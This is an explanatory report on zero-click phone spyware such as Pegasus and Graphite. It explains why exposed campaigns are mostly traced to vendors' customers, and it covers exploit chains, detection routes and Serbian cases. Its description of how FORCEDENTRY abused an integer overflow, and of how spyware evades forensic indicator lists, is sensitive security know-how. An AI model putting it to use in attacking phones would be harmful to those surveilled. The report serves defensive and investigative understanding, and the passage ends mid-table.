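# Why exposed zero-click phone spyware campaigns are mostly traced to vendors' customers and rarely to top-tier intelligence agencies

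## What is a zero-click phone attack, and what counts as exposing one?

A zero-click attack compromises a phone without its owner tapping, opening or visiting anything. The attacker sends a message or places a call, software on the phone processes it automatically, and a flaw in that software lets the attacker run code on the phone. The attacker can then read private messages, including encrypted ones, and turn on the microphone and camera. CERT-FR's *Mobile Phones Threat Landscape Since 2015* (2025), a survey by the French government's computer emergency team, lists documented cases going back to 2018 and ranks spyware delivered this way as the most sophisticated threat to phones.

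Most of the zero-click attacks that outsiders have documented used spyware that a private company had sold to a government. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Outsiders have tied very few such attacks to the intelligence services with the most money and skill, such as those of the United States, Israel and China. When Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, analysed a captured NSO exploit, they wrote that the company's abilities rivalled those people had attributed to only a handful of states. Those states presumably still have these abilities, so it seems strange that so few attacks have been traced to them. They may attack phones this way less often than the vendors' customers do, or they may get caught less often. Which explanation is right matters to anyone with secrets these services would want, such as an AI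 company, who has never found an infection.

### From a message to the whole phone

A phone processes an incoming message before its owner sees anything. It decodes any pictures, for instance, and the decoding software may contain mistakes. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a mistake. Messaging apps make good entry points because nearly every phone has one and the attacker needs little to reach the target. For Apple's iMessage, a phone number or an account name is enough.

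FORCEDENTRY, the exploit that Beer and Groß analysed, took advantage of how iMessage handled GIFs. Apple wanted animated GIFs to loop forever, so the phone made an altered copy of every incoming file whose name ended in ".gif" before it displayed the message. The copying code ignored the name and guessed the file's real format, so anyone who could send a message could reach more than 20 image decoders. NSO sent a PDF with a ".gif" name that contained an image in JBIG2, an old compression format for office scanners. The JBIG2 decoder added up sizes in a counter that a crafted file could push past its maximum, making the counter wrap round to a small number. The phone then set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it.

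That overflow let the attackers change memory they should not have been able to touch, but they still had to calculate where to write, and an image decoder has no programming language for the calculation. They therefore built a small computer, with registers and a 64-bit adder, from more than 70,000 drawing commands that each performed a logical operation on bits. It ran entirely within a single pass of the decoder.

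Even this gave the attackers access to only one part of the phone. Phones confine programs to sandboxes so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest, and the improvised computer was there to launch the next exploit, which broke out of the sandbox. An exploit chain is a series of exploits that takes an attack from a first foothold to control of the phone. CERT-FR describes the aim as getting the spyware as close as possible to the core of the system, past each layer of protection in turn. Amnesty International's glossary of the surveillance trade says that a full chain against up-to-date phones can sell for millions of euros. Discovery can destroy that value, because the phone's maker will fix the flaws. People in the trade call this burning an exploit.

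The implant, the spying software itself, arrives last, then collects data and sends it back. According to CERT-FR, recent versions of Pegasus exist only in the phone's working memory and hide their traffic within iMessage traffic. Most implants delivered by zero-click attacks are non-persistent, meaning that a restart wipes them and the attacker has to infect the phone again. This hinders investigators more than attackers, because investigators may receive a phone weeks later, when the implant is gone and only small traces remain in the logs.

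"Zero-click" is a different property from "zero-day", though reports often confuse the two. A zero-day is a software flaw that someone exploits before its maker has released a fix. Some attacks are both. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) examines an exploit chain that worked in 2023 on the newest version of Apple's iPhone software, with no action from the victim. A more recent attack seems to have been zero-click only. *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (Citizen Lab, 2026) reports an infection dating from December 2025 and January 2026. The Citizen Lab, a research institute at the University of Toronto, believes the attacker used an iMessage flaw that Apple had fixed by iOS 18.4.1, and *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (Mascellino, 2026) dates that fix to April 2025. If both are right, the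 student's phone was running old software, and the attacker did not have to risk exposing a flaw that Apple had not yet fixed.

### Attacks that resemble zero-click

Until the late 2010s, the standard method was the one-click attack. The target received a link, for example by text message, and the attack ran only if they opened it. Some vendors still work this way. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), which draws on leaked files from the vendor Intellexa, found that the company's Predator spyware relied almost entirely on links that loaded an exploit for the phone's web browser. Sending a link is risky because a wary target can pass it to a forensic expert instead of opening it.

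Intellexa developed ways to open the malicious link without the target's help. One system, Mars, sits in the network of a cooperating phone company or internet provider and inserts the link into the target's browsing when the target visits an unencrypted site. Another, Aladdin, buys advertising space and shows a malicious ad to a specific internet address, and viewing the ad is enough to trigger the attack. Amnesty International calls this "zero-click like", which is roughly accurate because the target does nothing unusual. But the phone still has to load web content that carries the attack, so *web-delivered* is a better name.

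The press seldom distinguishes between the two, and researchers don't always either. In October 2026 Citizen Lab's *advertising intelligence* page announced the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware delivered through targeted ads, in a case involving infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Woollacott (2026) covered the finding in *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware*. That title omits the qualification about delivery, which makes the claim too broad, since Beer and Groß had published their analysis of a zero-click exploit caught in real use five years earlier. Part of the confusion is that "zero-click" began as sales talk. Amnesty International's glossary defines it as a marketing term for any route that needs no action from the target, which also covers attacks from a fake phone mast or a hostile Wi-Fi network nearby.

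Web-delivered attacks and true zero-click attacks leave different evidence. A web-delivered attack needs a page or an ad server on the public internet, where a researcher who has never met a victim might find it, whereas a true zero-click attack goes straight to one phone. Counting the two together makes zero-click attacks look easier to catch than they are.

### Maker, seller, operator

One of the three main ways governments get phone-hacking tools is for an agency to build its own. CERT-FR says states usually do this for reasons of sovereignty, and that it takes heavy spending and many skilled people.

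An agency can also buy from a contractor that sells only to a closed group of allied governments. These firms rarely make the news, but a theft exposed one of them. The US Department of Justice's press release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (February 2026) reports that Peter Williams stole eight exploit components, which his employer meant only for the US government and select allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identifies the employer as Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris.

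Spyware vendors sell to many governments. Beer and Groß describe the vendors' business as providing access for states that have no hacking capability of their own. These customers need money but not decades of expertise. The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses* cites a court filing that puts the price of a one-year licence for NSO's attacks through WhatsApp at up to $6.8 million.

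The operator is whoever chooses the targets and receives the data. An agency that builds its own tool is both maker and operator. Otherwise the two are different bodies, and the seller may be a third, such as a broker who deals in exploits that other people wrote. When a vendor is involved, it can be less clear who operates the tool. NSO maintains that only its clients operate Pegasus, yet in WhatsApp's lawsuit over the hacking of 1,400 users, a former employee of an NSO affiliate testified that the customer enters a phone number and presses "Install", and that the system does the rest. In a 2023 training video, Intellexa's staff appear able to log in remotely to at least ten customers' systems. In both cases, though, a government chose the targets, so it makes sense to call that government the operator.

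Attack tools can also pass from one group to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks a web-delivered iPhone kit containing 23 exploits that make up five full chains. In February 2025, a surveillance vendor's customer was using parts of it. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit changed hands. Its origin is also unclear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify saw similarities to earlier frameworks from actors affiliated with the US government. Even if those similarities reflect a common author, they would not show who attacked the Ukrainian sites.

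A top-tier agency is an intelligence service that can develop its own exploits or commission them exclusively. The clearest candidates are the services of Israel, China and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The label describes an agency's capability, not whether its conduct is lawful. The line is hard to draw for some states. CERT-FR counts Russia among the states with a domestic phone-hacking industry, but it also notes that a reputedly Russian group used exploits in 2023 and 2024 that resembled those of NSO and Intellexa. Some states that have good tools also buy commercial ones, because a product with many customers makes it harder to tell which of them was behind an attack.

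### Four stages of exposure

A campaign counts as exposed once someone has published enough evidence for outsiders to know that it took place. How much they know varies a great deal, and it helps to mark off four stages:

1. Someone notices an anomaly.
2. An investigator confirms that an attacker compromised the phone.
3. Investigators identify the tool.
4. Someone identifies the government that operated it.

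Suppose a foreign government has infected the phone of a trade negotiator, Ana. Apple sends her a threat notification, warning that it believes someone has singled her out for a spyware attack. If she takes it for a scam and deletes it, or restarts the phone and clears the implant from memory, the case ends there as an anomaly. If she instead takes the phone straight to a forensic lab, the lab finds that an incoming message crashed a system process and that an unknown program then started with privileges it should not have had. That confirms a compromise, but the case stops again if nothing in the logs matches spyware the lab has seen before. A year later, researchers identify the tool when the same program name turns up on another victim's phone, along with traces of a server already linked to a particular vendor. They may never learn which of the vendor's customers targeted Ana, unless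 a court or a leak produces the contract and the list of targets.

Real cases have stopped at each of these points. TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* covers a wave of notifications reported in early November 2026, but a notification alone does not prove that an attack succeeded. The stages can also happen out of order. In January 2025, WhatsApp told the Italian editor Francesco Cancellato that someone had targeted him with Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon, so the tool was identified from the start. But Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* reports that an examination of his phone found no confirmation that the infection had worked.

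Identifying the spyware used in an attack can take a long time. In November 2023, researchers documented a zero-click attack on two members of Serbian civil society but found too few traces to confirm which spyware was used, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that a later investigation attributed both cases to Pegasus.

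Identifying the operator is even harder than identifying the spyware, and CyberScoop notes that investigators rarely determine who used Pegasus in a given case. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports that the same attacking iMessage account left traces on two journalists' phones. Because each customer of a spyware company normally has its own infrastructure, the researchers concluded that a single customer had targeted both journalists, but they could not identify that customer. The evidence that identifies an operator tends to come from outside the phone. For example, CERT-FR says a parliamentary report established that the Italian intelligence services were responsible for using Graphite against two members of a migrant-rescue group.

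This makes the comparison unequal. Once investigators recognise Pegasus on a phone, the case counts as the work of a vendor's customer, even if nobody ever finds out which one. If an agency wrote its own implant, investigators have to identify the operator before the case can count as an agency's, unless a leak has already tied the tool to its maker. They may have no earlier sample to compare it with, especially if the agency used the implant on only a few people. They can learn a great deal about the tool and still not know who used it, as with Operation Triangulation, the iPhone campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2023.

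## How lopsided is the public record?

The claim that vendors' customers dominate the exposed zero-click attacks is based on a short list of cases, and the table below gives the main ones. Each campaign in the table must have attacked phones in 2019 or later, without any action by the owner and without a web page. Someone must also have published technical evidence that the attackers targeted real people; a threat notification or an unexplained crash alone is not enough. Attacks that investigators reported together share a row, even if several governments were behind them. The last column gives the furthest stage each case has reached. A case reaches the operator stage only if officials have confirmed which government was responsible.

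| Attacks | Targets and entry point | Tool | Suspected operator | Found by | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 1,400 people, through WhatsApp calls | Pegasus | Several NSO customers | WhatsApp | Tool |
| 2019–2020 | Catalan politicians and activists, through iMessage | Pegasus | Spain | Citizen Lab | Operator, for some targets |
| 2019–2023 | Kaspersky staff and others, through iMessage (Operation Triangulation) | Implant of unknown make | United States, accused by Russia | Kaspersky | Tool, but not its maker |
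| 2020 | Al Jazeera journalists, through iMessage | Pegasus | Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Citizen Lab | Tool |
| 2021 | Activists in Bahrain and elsewhere, through iMessage (FORCEDENTRY) | Pegasus | Bahrain and others | Citizen Lab | Tool |
| 2021 | Journalists and opposition figures in several countries, through calendar invitations | Spyware from the Israeli vendor QuaDream | Not identified | Citizen Lab and Microsoft | Tool |
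| 2022 | Mexican human rights defenders, through services built into the iPhone | Pegasus | Mexico | Citizen Lab | Tool |
| 2023 | Employee of a civil society group based in Washington, through iMessage (BLASTPASS) | Pegasus | Not identified | Citizen Lab | Tool |
| 2023 | Two members of Serbian civil society | Pegasus | Serbia | SHARE Foundation, Access Now, Amnesty International and Citizen Lab | Tool |
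| 2024–2025 | About 90 people, through WhatsApp | Graphite | Italy, for some targets | WhatsApp and Citizen Lab | Operator, for some targets |
| 2025 | Two journalists, through iMessage | Graphite | One customer, not identified | Citizen Lab | Tool |
| 2025 | Fewer than 200 people, through WhatsApp and Apple's image software | Unknown | Not identified | WhatsApp and Apple | Attack confirmed, tool unknown |
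| 2025–2026 | Serbian student activist, through iMessage | Pegasus | Not established | Citizen Lab | Tool |

Eleven of the 13 rows involve a vendor's spyware. One, Operation Triangulation, is a suspected agency operation, and nobody has publicly identified the tool used in the remaining case.

This result doesn't depend much on how one counts. If the unexplained WhatsApp attacks of 2025 turned out to be an agency's work, vendors' customers would still lead 11 to two. Giving each government its own row would widen the gap, because several of NSO's customers used the same exploits.

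The rows are less independent than they look, though. Eight of the 11 vendor cases involve Pegasus and the other three involve two more products, so the table largely records how often researchers have caught one company's customers. Citizen Lab helped find 10 of the 13 cases, so the table also partly reflects whose phones the group examines.

### Google's zero-day count

Google's yearly review of zero-days is a useful check because it covers a much wider range of attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Google could say who was behind 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Surveillance vendors and their customers exploited 15 and probably another three. State espionage groups exploited 12 and probably another three. Financially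 motivated groups exploited or probably exploited the remaining nine.

This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups. It is weak evidence for the pattern in the table, because the vendors' lead is three flaws and Google has no attribution for 48. If state groups exploited four more of those 48 than vendors did, state groups would be ahead. The figures for single countries also change by more than three from year to year. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, while the Chinese total fell from 12 in 2023 to five and then rose to at least ten.

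A count of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of campaigns. Several of the exploit chains that researchers found in 2025 used three or more flaws, which Charrier and colleagues say inflated the mobile total, whereas one flaw can be enough to break into a firewall. Counting flaws therefore exaggerates the activity of whoever attacks phones. But it can understate the vendors' activity, because a vendor may supply one exploit to many governments and Google counts the flaw once.

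Most of the 90 flaws are unrelated to zero-click attacks on phones. Forty-three were in business software and equipment, and only 15 were in mobile operating systems. Even an attack that arrives as a message may require a click. Between July 2024 and February 2025, someone uploaded suspicious image files to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site. The files exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-decoding software, and their names suggested that targets had received them over WhatsApp. A Samsung service scans new pictures automatically, but WhatsApp is not meant to download pictures from strangers until the user taps them. Google found no sign that the attackers could bypass this restriction, so it classed the attack as one-click. In the unexplained 2025 case, the attackers bypassed it by combining a similar flaw in Apple's image software with one in WhatsApp that made the app process content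 from an address they had chosen.

All 90 flaws in the data have patches, so the count cannot include any flaw that an agency is using and nobody else has discovered.

The review gives clearer evidence that state groups and vendors break into different things. Just over half of the zero-day use that Google attributed to state groups was against security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation's network to the internet. These devices seldom run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers, so an intruder can stay undetected for a long time. Vendors concentrated on phones and browsers. Groups linked to China exploited at least ten of the 15 flaws attributed to state groups, so investigators do catch a top-tier state's hackers using zero-days, though they tend to catch them inside network equipment.

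A breakdown of the 15 mobile flaws by actor would be the best test, but Google does not give one. If about eight of the 15 state zero-days were in edge devices and security appliances, at most about seven could have been in phones. The true number is probably well below that, since state groups probably used some against desktop computers or other business software. This estimate is consistent with the table, but it cannot show how large the gap is on phones.

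Clément Lecigne of Google told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks sell primarily to nation-states. The review therefore mostly compares governments that buy exploits from vendors with governments that have their own hacking groups.

### Is it still "mostly mercenary" in 2026?

In November 2026, the phone-security company iVerify reported that criminals were responsible for about three quarters of the spyware infections it had detected that year. The criminals used two leaked exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, while the other quarter of the infections involved mercenary spyware such as Pegasus (Smalley, 2026, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*).

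DarkSword is a JavaScript exploit chain, delivered through web pages, that targets iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Its implant can copy messages, photos, passwords, and browsing and call histories. When researchers disclosed the kit in March 2026, it already had several users. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that summarised the disclosure, noted that attackers were deploying it broadly rather than choosing targets carefully. One early user was UNC6353, a suspected Russia-aligned group. Antoniuk (2026), in *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*, reports that the security company Lookout traced the group's attacks on Ukrainians back to at least late 2025.

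Later users improved the implant. In August 2026, iVerify found a variant called P7 on a bank employee's iPhone. *Gefahr für iPhones* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports that P7 relies on no new flaws, but that its developers greatly improved the malware that runs after DarkSword has taken over the phone.

Parker (2026), in *Half-Click Attacks*, describes one way P7 reached ordinary people:

1. In September 2026, someone registered the expired domain of a shopping-analytics service.
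2. Online shops that had never removed the old tracking code began loading whatever the new owner served.
3. Traffic brokers sold some of the shops' visitors on to a fake cryptocurrency trading site.
4. The site checked for Safari on a vulnerable version of iOS and, if it found one, served DarkSword.

Advertising gives criminals an even more efficient route, because ad platforms let them pay to reach only phones running iOS versions the exploit works on. Parker, of iVerify, describes two separate groups attacking the same person with different DarkSword variants. The first attack came through an ad while the person was scrolling through Instagram, and the second required a click on a link. iVerify thinks both groups were after cryptocurrency.

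Spies and thieves have used the same iPhone exploit kit. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* attributes a large campaign against iPhones and Android phones to APT29, a group widely believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes three ways the attackers reached victims: hacked websites, lookalikes of well-known sites, and a Ukrainian analytics service whose script they altered for a week. They used the DarkSword exploit chain against iPhones running iOS 18.5. Helme (2026), in *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites*, identified it as the kit he had found cryptocurrency thieves using a month earlier. Finding DarkSword on a phone therefore does not show whether a thief or an intelligence service put it there.

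All of these attacks are web-delivered, although many people have called them zero-click. *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign* (Antoniuk, 2026) uses that label for the APT29 operation, and *New hacking campaign targets iOS and Android devices through zero-click attacks* (Sellers, 2026) uses it for what appears to be the same one. Sekoia calls it a watering hole campaign, meaning the attackers infected sites they expected their targets to visit. Parker classes watering holes as one-click attacks and invents a middle category, "half-click", for ads. So the same operation can be one-click or zero-click depending on the definition.

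| Attack | Operator | How it reached the device | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSword against Ukrainians, from late 2025 | UNC6353, suspected Russia-aligned | Hacked news and government websites | Watering hole |
| Poisoned Source, 2026 | APT29, linked to Russia's SVR | Hacked sites, lookalike sites and an altered analytics script | Watering hole, zero-click |
| DarkSword thefts, 2026 | Criminals | Ads, links and an expired analytics domain | Half-click, one-click |
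| AdFection, 2024–2025 | Unidentified user of spyware from the vendor Candiru | Targeted ads | Zero-click |

Citizen Lab described the AdFection case at Al Jazeera as zero-click spyware delivered through ads. Its *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* explains that an Israeli company, Discover-Tech, linked spyware firms to the online advertising market. Discover-Tech's platform let these firms profile millions of users and then send an attack to the few they wanted. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that at least 45 journalists had infected devices but does not say how many of those devices were phones, which is another reason to keep the case out of the first table.

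"Mostly mercenary" therefore still describes exposed zero-click attacks, the newest of which in the first table is a Pegasus infection, but it no longer describes the iPhone infections that iVerify detects. Adding web-delivered attacks to the first table would bring in more state operations and more vendor cases. But the state operations described here are all suspected Russian ones, so including them would do little to fill any gap left by unexposed American, British, Israeli or Chinese operations.

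iVerify's figures also do not show that vendors' customers have become less active. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans in 2026. If a quarter of those were mercenary, the rate was roughly 0.27 per 1,000, far below the 2.5 Pegasus infections per 1,000 devices that it reported in December 2024. But the people being scanned had changed. Two years ago many of them had a reason to suspect spyware, and since then the number of ordinary consumers using the free checks has quadrupled. Adding people whom no government wants to spy on lowers the mercenary rate even if the vendors' customers carry on exactly as before.

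The two categories in iVerify's breakdown also fit agencies poorly. They are criminals with Coruna or DarkSword, and mercenary spyware, which leaves no obvious place for APT29, let alone for an implant that an agency wrote itself. Apple's threat notifications refer to "mercenary" spyware, and anyone who judged the threat by them would have missed the wave of criminal attacks. Starks (2026), in *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone*, reports that iVerify saw no Apple notification for any phone infected through DarkSword or Coruna.

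By the end of November, messaging companies were responding to much larger attacks than any in the first table. WhatsApp said it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update, and Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote that attackers were hacking iPhone users "on a massive scale". Neither company named the tools, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) identifies kits such as Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause.

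The APT29 campaign is in the public record partly because of how researchers found it. According to Antoniuk, the investigation began with malicious code on a Ukrainian gas producer's website, so nobody needed a victim's phone to start. Helme later found an unpublished delivery server and a website that was still infected. APT29 also had relatively little to lose from discovery, because the flaws it used already had fixes.

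## By what routes do hidden phone infections come to light?

Researchers uncovered APT29's campaign through an infected website. A true zero-click attack leaves no such website, so investigators have to find evidence in the records of the company whose messaging service carried the attack, on the phone, on the spyware's servers, on a network the phone used, or in documents leaked or released by a court. Most of these sources are better for identifying the tool than for identifying the government that used it.

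### Warnings from the platforms

The company that runs a messaging service is well placed to spot an attack. WhatsApp cannot read people's messages, which are end-to-end encrypted, but its servers set up every call and deliver every message. If its engineers catch an account sending malformed data, they can look up everyone else that account contacted, so one discovery can reveal many targets, such as the roughly 1,400 people in the 2019 case. To name the tool, the company must also link the attacking accounts or servers to a vendor. WhatsApp could do this for Graphite partly because Citizen Lab had shared its map of Paragon's servers. The accounts rarely lead back to a particular government because anyone can open one. The method can also fail if the malicious messages look like ordinary traffic, which is most likely when the exploit is new and only a few people receive it.

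Apple has sent threat notifications several times a year since 2021, to users in more than 150 countries. It says it relies solely on its own threat intelligence and investigations to detect the attacks. It won't explain what triggers a warning, because that could help attackers avoid detection. The warning now appears on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings, and Apple also sends it by email. Users can check that it is genuine by signing in to their Apple account, where a real notification appears at the top of the page. Ana, the trade negotiator in the earlier example, could have checked hers this way before deleting it as a scam.

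She learns little else from the notification. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, drawing on an explainer by the digital rights group Access Now, notes that recipients do not learn who was behind the attack. They need a forensic examination to find out whether it succeeded. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reports that such examinations have confirmed spyware on recipients' phones in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. Citizen Lab tells recipients to presume that their phones are infected, which is sensible advice for someone at risk, but infections can't be counted on that presumption.

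Apple sent two large rounds of spyware notifications in the second half of 2026, and the August round went to users in 110 countries. In Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton takes the number and spread of people posting about their warnings as a clear sign that "something bigger is going on". He may be right, but Apple also made the warnings more prominent in August, so more people would have noticed and posted about them even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

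Press reports differ on how many countries were covered by the next round of warnings, which began at the end of October. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) takes its figure from a screenshot of the notification posted by Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who checked several recipients' warnings. TechSpot also cites 99 but reports that Apple then confirmed 110. Since 110 was the August figure, and Smalley found on November 2 that Apple had not yet publicised the new round on its website, 99 is probably correct. The recipients included Ragıp Soylu, the Turkey bureau chief of Middle East Eye, who said it was his third warning of the year. Raiu said the logs so far contained no sign of compromise that could confirm who was responsible.

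Neither figure shows how many people Apple warned. A round of warnings that reaches 110 countries could involve fewer targets than one that reaches 99, so country counts are a poor measure of whether attacks are increasing.

### Traces on the phone

Even an iPhone's owner cannot inspect everything on it, so investigators usually work from a backup and from diagnostic logs that the phone can export. The backup contains messages, attachments and several databases, including one that records how much mobile data each process, or running program, has used. The logs record crashes and sometimes list processes that were still running when the phone shut down.

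In a clear case, these records show a crash followed by an unknown program, as on Ana's phone. If only the record of the crash survives, the investigator may be able to show that someone attacked the phone but cannot show that the attack worked.

Searching for all this by hand is slow. In 2021 Amnesty International released the Mobile Verification Toolkit, a free program that extracts the relevant records from a phone or its backup, arranges them in a timeline and compares them with lists of known traces. The lists include process names, web domains and the email addresses of iMessage accounts used in attacks. Each confirmed case can add entries to the lists, which investigators can then search for on every other phone they examine and in old backups.

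Citizen Lab found FORCEDENTRY by going back to an old backup. It had confirmed in March 2021 that a Saudi activist's iPhone was infected with Pegasus, and it had kept a backup of the phone. When its researchers looked at the backup again months later, they found the malicious ".gif" files, which had arrived just before the infection. Two traces then tied the new exploit to NSO:

- The spyware had deleted its process name from the data-usage database but had left behind records that referred to the missing name. Citizen Lab had seen this mistake only in Pegasus infections.
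- One of the processes was called "setframed", a name that the researchers had already found in a Pegasus attack on an Al Jazeera journalist in July 2020.

Although nobody had seen the exploit before, the spyware it installed was familiar. A vendor can replace an exploit that Apple has fixed, but if it keeps using the same spyware, investigators can still recognise its customers' attacks.

Lists of known traces don't help the first time an investigator encounters an agency's own implant. If the agency then changes the process names and servers before its next operation, a second investigator may not realise the two cases are related. Investigators can still find an unfamiliar implant because it does something odd, but they need a reason other than an automatic match with known traces to look closely at that particular phone.

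For the same reason, a clean result from the Mobile Verification Toolkit is weak evidence. It means the phone contains none of the traces on the lists, and the toolkit's documentation warns that public lists are not enough to declare a phone clean. Vendors can read those lists too and stop leaving the listed traces, so researchers have a reason to keep some traces secret. Wiping or replacing the phone can destroy the evidence before anyone examines it. Android phones tend to keep fewer useful records than iPhones, so infections on them are harder to confirm.

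### Servers, exploit code and network traffic

Spyware has to send the data it collects to a server, and a vendor that sells one system to many customers tends to set up all its customers' servers in a similar way. Researchers who know how one of these servers responds to a request can send that request across the internet and list every machine that responds the same way. Citizen Lab did this for Pegasus between 2016 and 2018. It sorted the matching servers into 36 groups, each probably belonging to one customer, and found signs of infected phones in 45 countries.

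This kind of scanning can expose a vendor's customers without anyone examining a phone. If nearly all the phones connected to one group of servers are in a single country, that country's government is the obvious suspect. But researchers need a known server to start from, and the vendor can rebuild its network once they publish. NSO took many Pegasus servers offline after Amnesty International and Citizen Lab described them in August 2018. If an agency set up its servers differently for each operation, finding one would not help researchers scan for the others.

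Investigators can also identify the spyware used in a single case by recognising a server. In February 2025, two journalists at BIRN, an investigative news network, received Viber messages containing links. Amnesty International determined with high confidence that the Serbian-language domain in the links was associated with Pegasus. But these were one-click attacks, and the target of a zero-click attack receives no link that investigators could compare with a list of known spyware domains.

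The same difficulty affects attempts to capture an exploit. In 2016 the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor forwarded suspicious text messages to Citizen Lab, whose researchers opened the link on a test iPhone and captured the whole exploit chain. This only works while the server is still sending the exploit, so attackers may make links expire quickly or serve the attack only to the intended phone. With a zero-click attack, the only copy investigators can get may be a file on the victim's phone, and the attacker will try to delete it. The FORCEDENTRY files happened to survive. Capturing the code can lead to a patch that makes the exploit useless, but it seldom identifies the operator, since several groups may be using the same exploits, as happened with Coruna.

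An employer can also monitor its own network. It can see which servers a phone contacts over the office Wi-Fi and how much data the phone sends, even if it cannot decrypt the contents. This is how Kaspersky first noticed Operation Triangulation. The employer does not have to recognise the spyware in advance, so this is one of the few methods that could work as well against an agency as against a vendor's customer. But someone has to store and study the traffic records, and they don't cover anything a phone sends over the mobile network. An implant that disguises its traffic as iMessage traffic, as CERT-FR says Pegasus does, may not stand out. Even a successful search finds only an anomaly, and the employer then needs a forensic examination to learn what caused it.

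### Leaks and court cases

Documents can reveal who operated the spyware, which technical evidence usually does not. In 2021 the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International obtained a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. They believed that NSO's customers had selected these numbers as possible targets, which NSO denied. Reporters used clusters in the list to infer which governments had chosen the numbers. The list also helped investigators decide which phones to examine. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus infections or attempted infections on 37 of them.

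Courts and parliaments can force people to hand over evidence. WhatsApp's lawsuit produced the testimony about how Pegasus customers launch an attack, and an Italian parliamentary inquiry established who had used Graphite against the migrant-rescue workers. These proceedings take time, and governments can refuse to cooperate on national security grounds. In Serbia, victims of phone hacking exposed in late 2024 filed criminal complaints that were still pending in court in September 2026, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026).

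Vendors' customers are more exposed to leaks and lawsuits than agencies that build their own tools. A vendor keeps records of its customers, its staff can testify, and an American technology company can sue it. An agency's records stay inside a government that can classify them. Insiders sometimes leak them, but investigators cannot count on that.

### The Serbian cases, from warning to finding

Several of these routes came together in Serbia in 2026. Student-led protests had begun there in November 2024, after the canopy of a railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. The country held local elections on March 29, 2026 and a parliamentary election on October 25. The first Pegasus case of the year went from infection to publication in four steps:

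1. Between December 2025 and January 2026, an attacker infected a student activist's iPhone through iMessage.
2. In August 2026, Apple sent out its notifications. Twelve people in Serbia, including the student, took their warnings to the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group with its own forensic experts.
3. SHARE and Citizen Lab examined the student's phone and found traces of Pegasus.
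4. On September 2, both organisations published the finding with the student's consent. They withheld the student's name and the exact date of the infection.

Citizen Lab said it had confirmed the infection and the use of a zero-click exploit. It had "high-confidence indicators" for the period in December and January but could not rule out infections at other times. It said only that it believed the attacker had used an iMessage flaw that Apple has since fixed. Citizen Lab did not publish the traces it found. Doing so would have shown NSO what to remove, but without them outsiders have to rely on Citizen Lab's judgement. Its record on Pegasus is a good reason to trust it.

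The student received the warning at least six months after the infection. Apple may have needed that long to detect the attack, or a later attempt may have triggered the warning. No public evidence shows which. The case shows that traces can last for months.

SHARE counted 14 targets in its September report. Twelve were the people Apple had warned, and the other two had NoviSpy, a cruder Android spyware, on their phones. Citizen Lab describes all 14 as recipients of Apple notifications, but SHARE's breakdown is more detailed and probably right. The Record reported that forensic work was continuing on the 11 phones that had received a notification but had no confirmed infection.

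Two more cases followed on October 19, six days before the parliamentary election. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, in 2026. According to SHARE's statement, carried in Federalna's *Novi slučajevi špijuniranja u Srbiji* (2026), the attack was zero-click. Apple sent a warning on August 13 to Rade Bajić, who had worked on a corruption case involving senior officials. *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says* (Satter, 2026) reports that neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish whether the attack had succeeded.

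| Who | Evidence | What investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Student activist | Apple notification and Pegasus traces | Infected, through iMessage |
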